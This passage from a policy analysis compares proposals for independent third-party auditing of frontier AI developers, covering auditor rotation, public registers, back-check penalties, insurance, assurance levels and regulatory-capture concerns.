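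For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues instead recommend that the lead auditor stay for several years and keep monitoring the company, so that the audit's conclusions stay valid and the auditors are unlikely to miss an important change. They rely on other protections for these audits, including using several audit organisations and having someone other than the developer pay. For ordinary audits, a developer's assessor could replace the lead tester every few years and keep the rest of the team, which would bring in a fresh opinion at much lower cost.

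### Making results harder to hide

A public register would list every outside assessment of a released model, including those that ended early. The assessor should file the entry when it signs the contract, because the developer has more reason to leave out an assessment that went badly. Each entry would give the assessor, the model version, the scope and, once known, the outcome. Entries could stay sealed until the model's release so that rivals don't learn about unfinished projects.

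The register addresses test-shopping, because a reader who can see two failures beside a pass will judge the pass differently. This argument rests mostly on logic, as nobody has tested such a register in AI. Researchers in other sciences, however, already register studies before they know the results, for a similar reason. A few clerks could run the register, since six developers are unlikely to commission more than a few dozen assessments a year. The bigger drawback is that some developers may invite fewer outsiders to test their models if they know every invitation will eventually become public.

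Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would help readers find results, but it would have no conclusion to list for an assessment that a developer cancelled.

Assessors also need a right to publish, because a register entry that reads "completed" reveals little. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, would let evaluators publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. How much they could publish would then depend on who decides what is confidential, and under METR's contract that autumn, Anthropic decided. An arbitrator could settle disputes over confidentiality, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but would need security clearance and enough technical knowledge to distinguish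 trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing.

The evidence for a right to publish is limited and comes mainly from METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its risk report. The right could also backfire while assessment is voluntary, because developers can refuse access. If the law required assessment, an auditor could treat an unjustified refusal of access as a sign of a problem, as financial auditors do.

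### How large must the penalty for a false pass be?

Back-checks should be easier in AI than in pollution control in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the assessor tested, while a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. Repeating a fixed evaluation on that copy should give a similar score. Repeating open-ended red-teaming is much less conclusive, because a second team may find flaws that an honest first team missed.

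Suppose that a public body back-checks 20% of reports, and that a check exposes a false pass half the time. An assessor that issues a false pass then has this chance of being caught:

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

If the assessor keeps its gain whether or not it is caught, cheating stops being worthwhile only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

0.1 × penalty > gain, so penalty > 10 × gain

If a false pass secures a repeat contract worth $1 million in profit, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter it. Many small assessors could not pay that, but losing their licence might cost them as much in future business. Checking every report would reduce the necessary penalty to $2 million. If the body still checked only a fifth of reports but exposed 90% of the false ones it checked, the necessary penalty would be about $5.6 million.

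The developer also gains from a false pass, often far more than the assessor does. If releasing a model a month early earns it an extra $20 million, only a penalty above $200 million would deter it at the same odds of being caught. The Illinois law caps penalties at $3 million per violation.

Heavy penalties also frighten honest assessors. Suppose back-checks wrongly condemn 5% of the honest reports examined. With a $10 million penalty, an honest assessor would face an average cost of $100,000 per report (0.2 × 0.05 × $10 million). That is between a sixth and a third of the fee Brundage and colleagues estimate for a short audit. The largest penalties should therefore apply only to faults that leave little room for argument, such as invented test runs, and not to attacks the team failed to think of.

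If the public body repeated one report in five, chosen at random, an assessor that writes two reports a year would have a 64% chance of avoiding any check that year (0.8 × 0.8). The public body could instead repeat a fifth of the tests in every report, so that every assessor is checked. Across twelve thorough audits, either approach would cost about $2.4 million a year if repeating work costs as much as doing it the first time. The public body would also need staff with the same deep access as the original assessor, so more people could leak secrets.

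### What an insurer would want to know

An insurer that covers a developer, or the businesses that use its models, could choose and pay the assessor itself. Suppose an assessor reports a 1% chance of a $100 million claim in the coming year. The insurer must charge at least $1 million to break even. If the assessor was lenient and the true chance is 3%, an insurer that charges $1 million will lose $2 million a year on average, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural employers of auditors for this reason.

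Insurers usually estimate the cost of a risk from thousands of past claims. Six AI developers releasing new models every few months provide almost no such history, and the worst disaster would exceed any policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary losses from using AI, such as a faulty agent that deletes a customer's records, and less well for the uncertain dangers of developing the most capable models. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from general policies, and to buy AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers it.

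| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Choosing a lenient assessor | Strong, but only as part of the Gujarat package | Delay and teams that don't know the developer |
| Common fund | Fear of losing the fee | The same package, plus the data on factory audits | At least $12 million a year for two thorough audits of each developer |
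| Rotation | Familiarity | Suggestive | Lost knowledge and wider spread of secrets |
| Register of engagements | Hidden failures | Sound in logic, untested in AI | Fewer voluntary invitations to test |
| Right to publish | Findings that the developer suppresses | Mostly one case | Disputes over secrets and refused access |
| Back-checks | False or careless reports | Strong, but only as part of the Gujarat package | About $2.4 million a year and more people with deep access |
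| Insurance | Mistakes that cost the assessor's employer nothing | Weak for the largest risks | Premiums, with no cover for the worst losses |

### Four levels of assurance

Reform proposals combine these safeguards in different ways. Brundage and colleagues start by defining how much confidence an audit can give, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out.
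- An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview its staff, so they can catch cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud.
- An AAL-3 audit runs for years, with full access to the company's models and decisions. It can uncover most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose.
- An AAL-4 audit adds constant verification, down to the computing hardware, and looks for deliberate deception by the company.

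The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the model. An AAL-3 audit could show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two higher levels would cost several million dollars a year, and when the paper appeared nobody could yet carry out an AAL-4 audit.

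A new non-profit body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would supervise the auditors. The United States created that board after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or have a second auditor repeat the first one's work.

### Licensed verifiers in California and Washington

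Fathom, an American non-profit, sponsored California's SB 813. It promotes the idea behind the bill, which is that the state decides what counts as safe enough and approves private organisations to verify that systems meet that standard. In the version before the Assembly privacy committee in July, ordinary AI auditors would have checked whether a system met the law's minimum. Approved verification organisations would also have judged whether it went substantially beyond that minimum. Developers choose whether to hire a verification organisation, so the state's power to discipline one matters only if developers want that organisation's approval.

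The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would make a similar system compulsory. Developers above roughly the same size as in Illinois would have to retain a licensed verifier twice a year. The draft doesn't specify who would pay, but "retain" suggests the developer. The director of CAISI would grant the licences and would have to revoke one if the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or models it had approved proved too dangerous.

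The draft gives officials much more information than the Illinois law does. The verifier would send its report directly to CAISI, which could also demand the unredacted supporting material. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that. CAISI could order an extra audit to reproduce the first one's findings, which amounts to a back-check. The public would see less, because the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

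It also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The drafters evidently feared that nobody would take the work otherwise. But with so few lawsuits possible, disciplining verifiers would fall almost entirely to CAISI, which has been unstable. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. The audit system would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

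### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a single body to do much of the testing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

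Under this plan, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States. Industry would provide most of the testing body's funding so that it could afford good researchers and enough computing power. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance.

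With a single tester, developers can't shop around for a lenient assessor, but there is also nobody to replace the tester if it performs badly. Hassabis does want outside auditors to help. He hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

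### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's plan

Anthropic prefers a stronger government role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares its proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is a little more flexible, letting policymakers begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it later. It also proposes penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. These penalties could be as large as the back-check calculation requires.

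Under the framework, each developer would engage at least one independent evaluator to read the uncensored risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review. The framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund to keep them independent of any one developer, though each developer would still choose its own evaluator. It also recommends that governments explore licensing evaluators.

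In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to stop risky training. Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, to give evaluators time to examine it. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI has backed a House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, that would also place outside evaluators inside developers.

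An evaluator who works inside the company can notice problems that a visitor would miss, such as a safety test that staff quietly dropped. But embedded evaluators also socialize with the people they assess, which can make them less impartial, so they need rotation more than visiting evaluators do.

| Proposal | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Who disciplines it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Mostly the developer; independently selected teams at AAL-4 | The developer at first; someone else from AAL-3 | A non-profit body with government-approved standards |
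| State-approved verifiers (Fathom, SB 813) | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | A state agency |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | Apparently the developer | The director of CAISI |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody; the body tests the models | Mostly the industry | The federal government oversees the body |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer | Open; suggests public or pooled money | Open; suggests licensing |

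In most of these proposals the developer keeps the choice of assessor, the part of the usual arrangement that the Gujarat researchers removed first.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need agreed measurements, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, a duty on the company to fix what they find and a clear division of responsibilities. The draft Great American AI Act does well on reporting failed checks but is weaker on the duty to fix problems. A developer must report what it has done about the verifier's recommendations, "if any", but the draft's audit rules do not make a release depend on a favourable report.

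### Would the largest developers control the system?

Some critics expect large developers to write rules that keep smaller rivals out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every developer equally would protect the leader's position. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

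The thresholds in most of these proposals answer part of this objection. Two thorough audits a year would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 4% of its revenue, but the draft Act would exempt it from them. Anthropic's framework would also exempt it, unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Without a similar spending test, the draft Act would also exempt a heavily funded young company with a very capable model and little revenue. That exemption would be a safety problem, though it would do little to hinder competition.

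Better evidence supports the opposite concern, that the industry's own regulator would be too lenient with its largest members. According to Kahn, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms and so has some interest in finding misconduct, identified at least 13 brokers it thought deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Sacks objected to Amodei's plan but had seen merit in Hassabis's FINRA-style body in July.

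Companies may also get the benefits of regulation before the safeguards exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI proposal describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the assessors. In its framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as what Anthropic proposes.

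### Would a private seal make unsafe models look safe?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. An employer could truthfully advertise that its tool had passed an audit, even though applicants might be no better off.

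The draft Great American AI Act defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a model that it considered quite dangerous, as long as it also expected large benefits. The verifier would be nearly immune from lawsuits if it was wrong. Most people who heard that an independent expert had approved the model would assume that the expert considered it much safer.

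Stating the level of assurance would help careful readers. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit covers only what the auditors found in a three-week evaluation, so it is clearly not a guarantee. But a developer's advertising may leave out the limits, so the law would also have to stop companies from presenting a narrow report as general approval. This risk is a reason not to give developers legal protection in return for an assessment, but it isn't a reason to reject outside assessment itself, since a model released without one is no safer.

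### Would heavy rules freeze a young field?

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Londono adds that stricter legislation would have to survive a presidential veto. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

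Another reason for caution is that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and experts disagree about the main risks, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A law that named today's tests could oblige developers to keep passing them long after the tests had become meaningless. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly doubted that the seven-member commission in one version of SB 813 could know enough to set standards for AI in medicine, banking, transport and every other field.

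Reviewing updates would also delay their release. If every significant update needed a 30-day review, a developer that produced one every two weeks would always have two or three versions waiting. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon products because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

Several proposals are meant to keep the rules from going out of date. Hassabis would replace outdated tests every few months, and the draft Act would expire after three years. The draft would also require revoking the licence of any verifier whose methods are obsolete, which is riskier because the field is so small that developers might be left with nobody to hire. The concern about outdated rules applies least to a register of engagements and a right to publish, which would work just as well when the tests change because they don't prescribe any.
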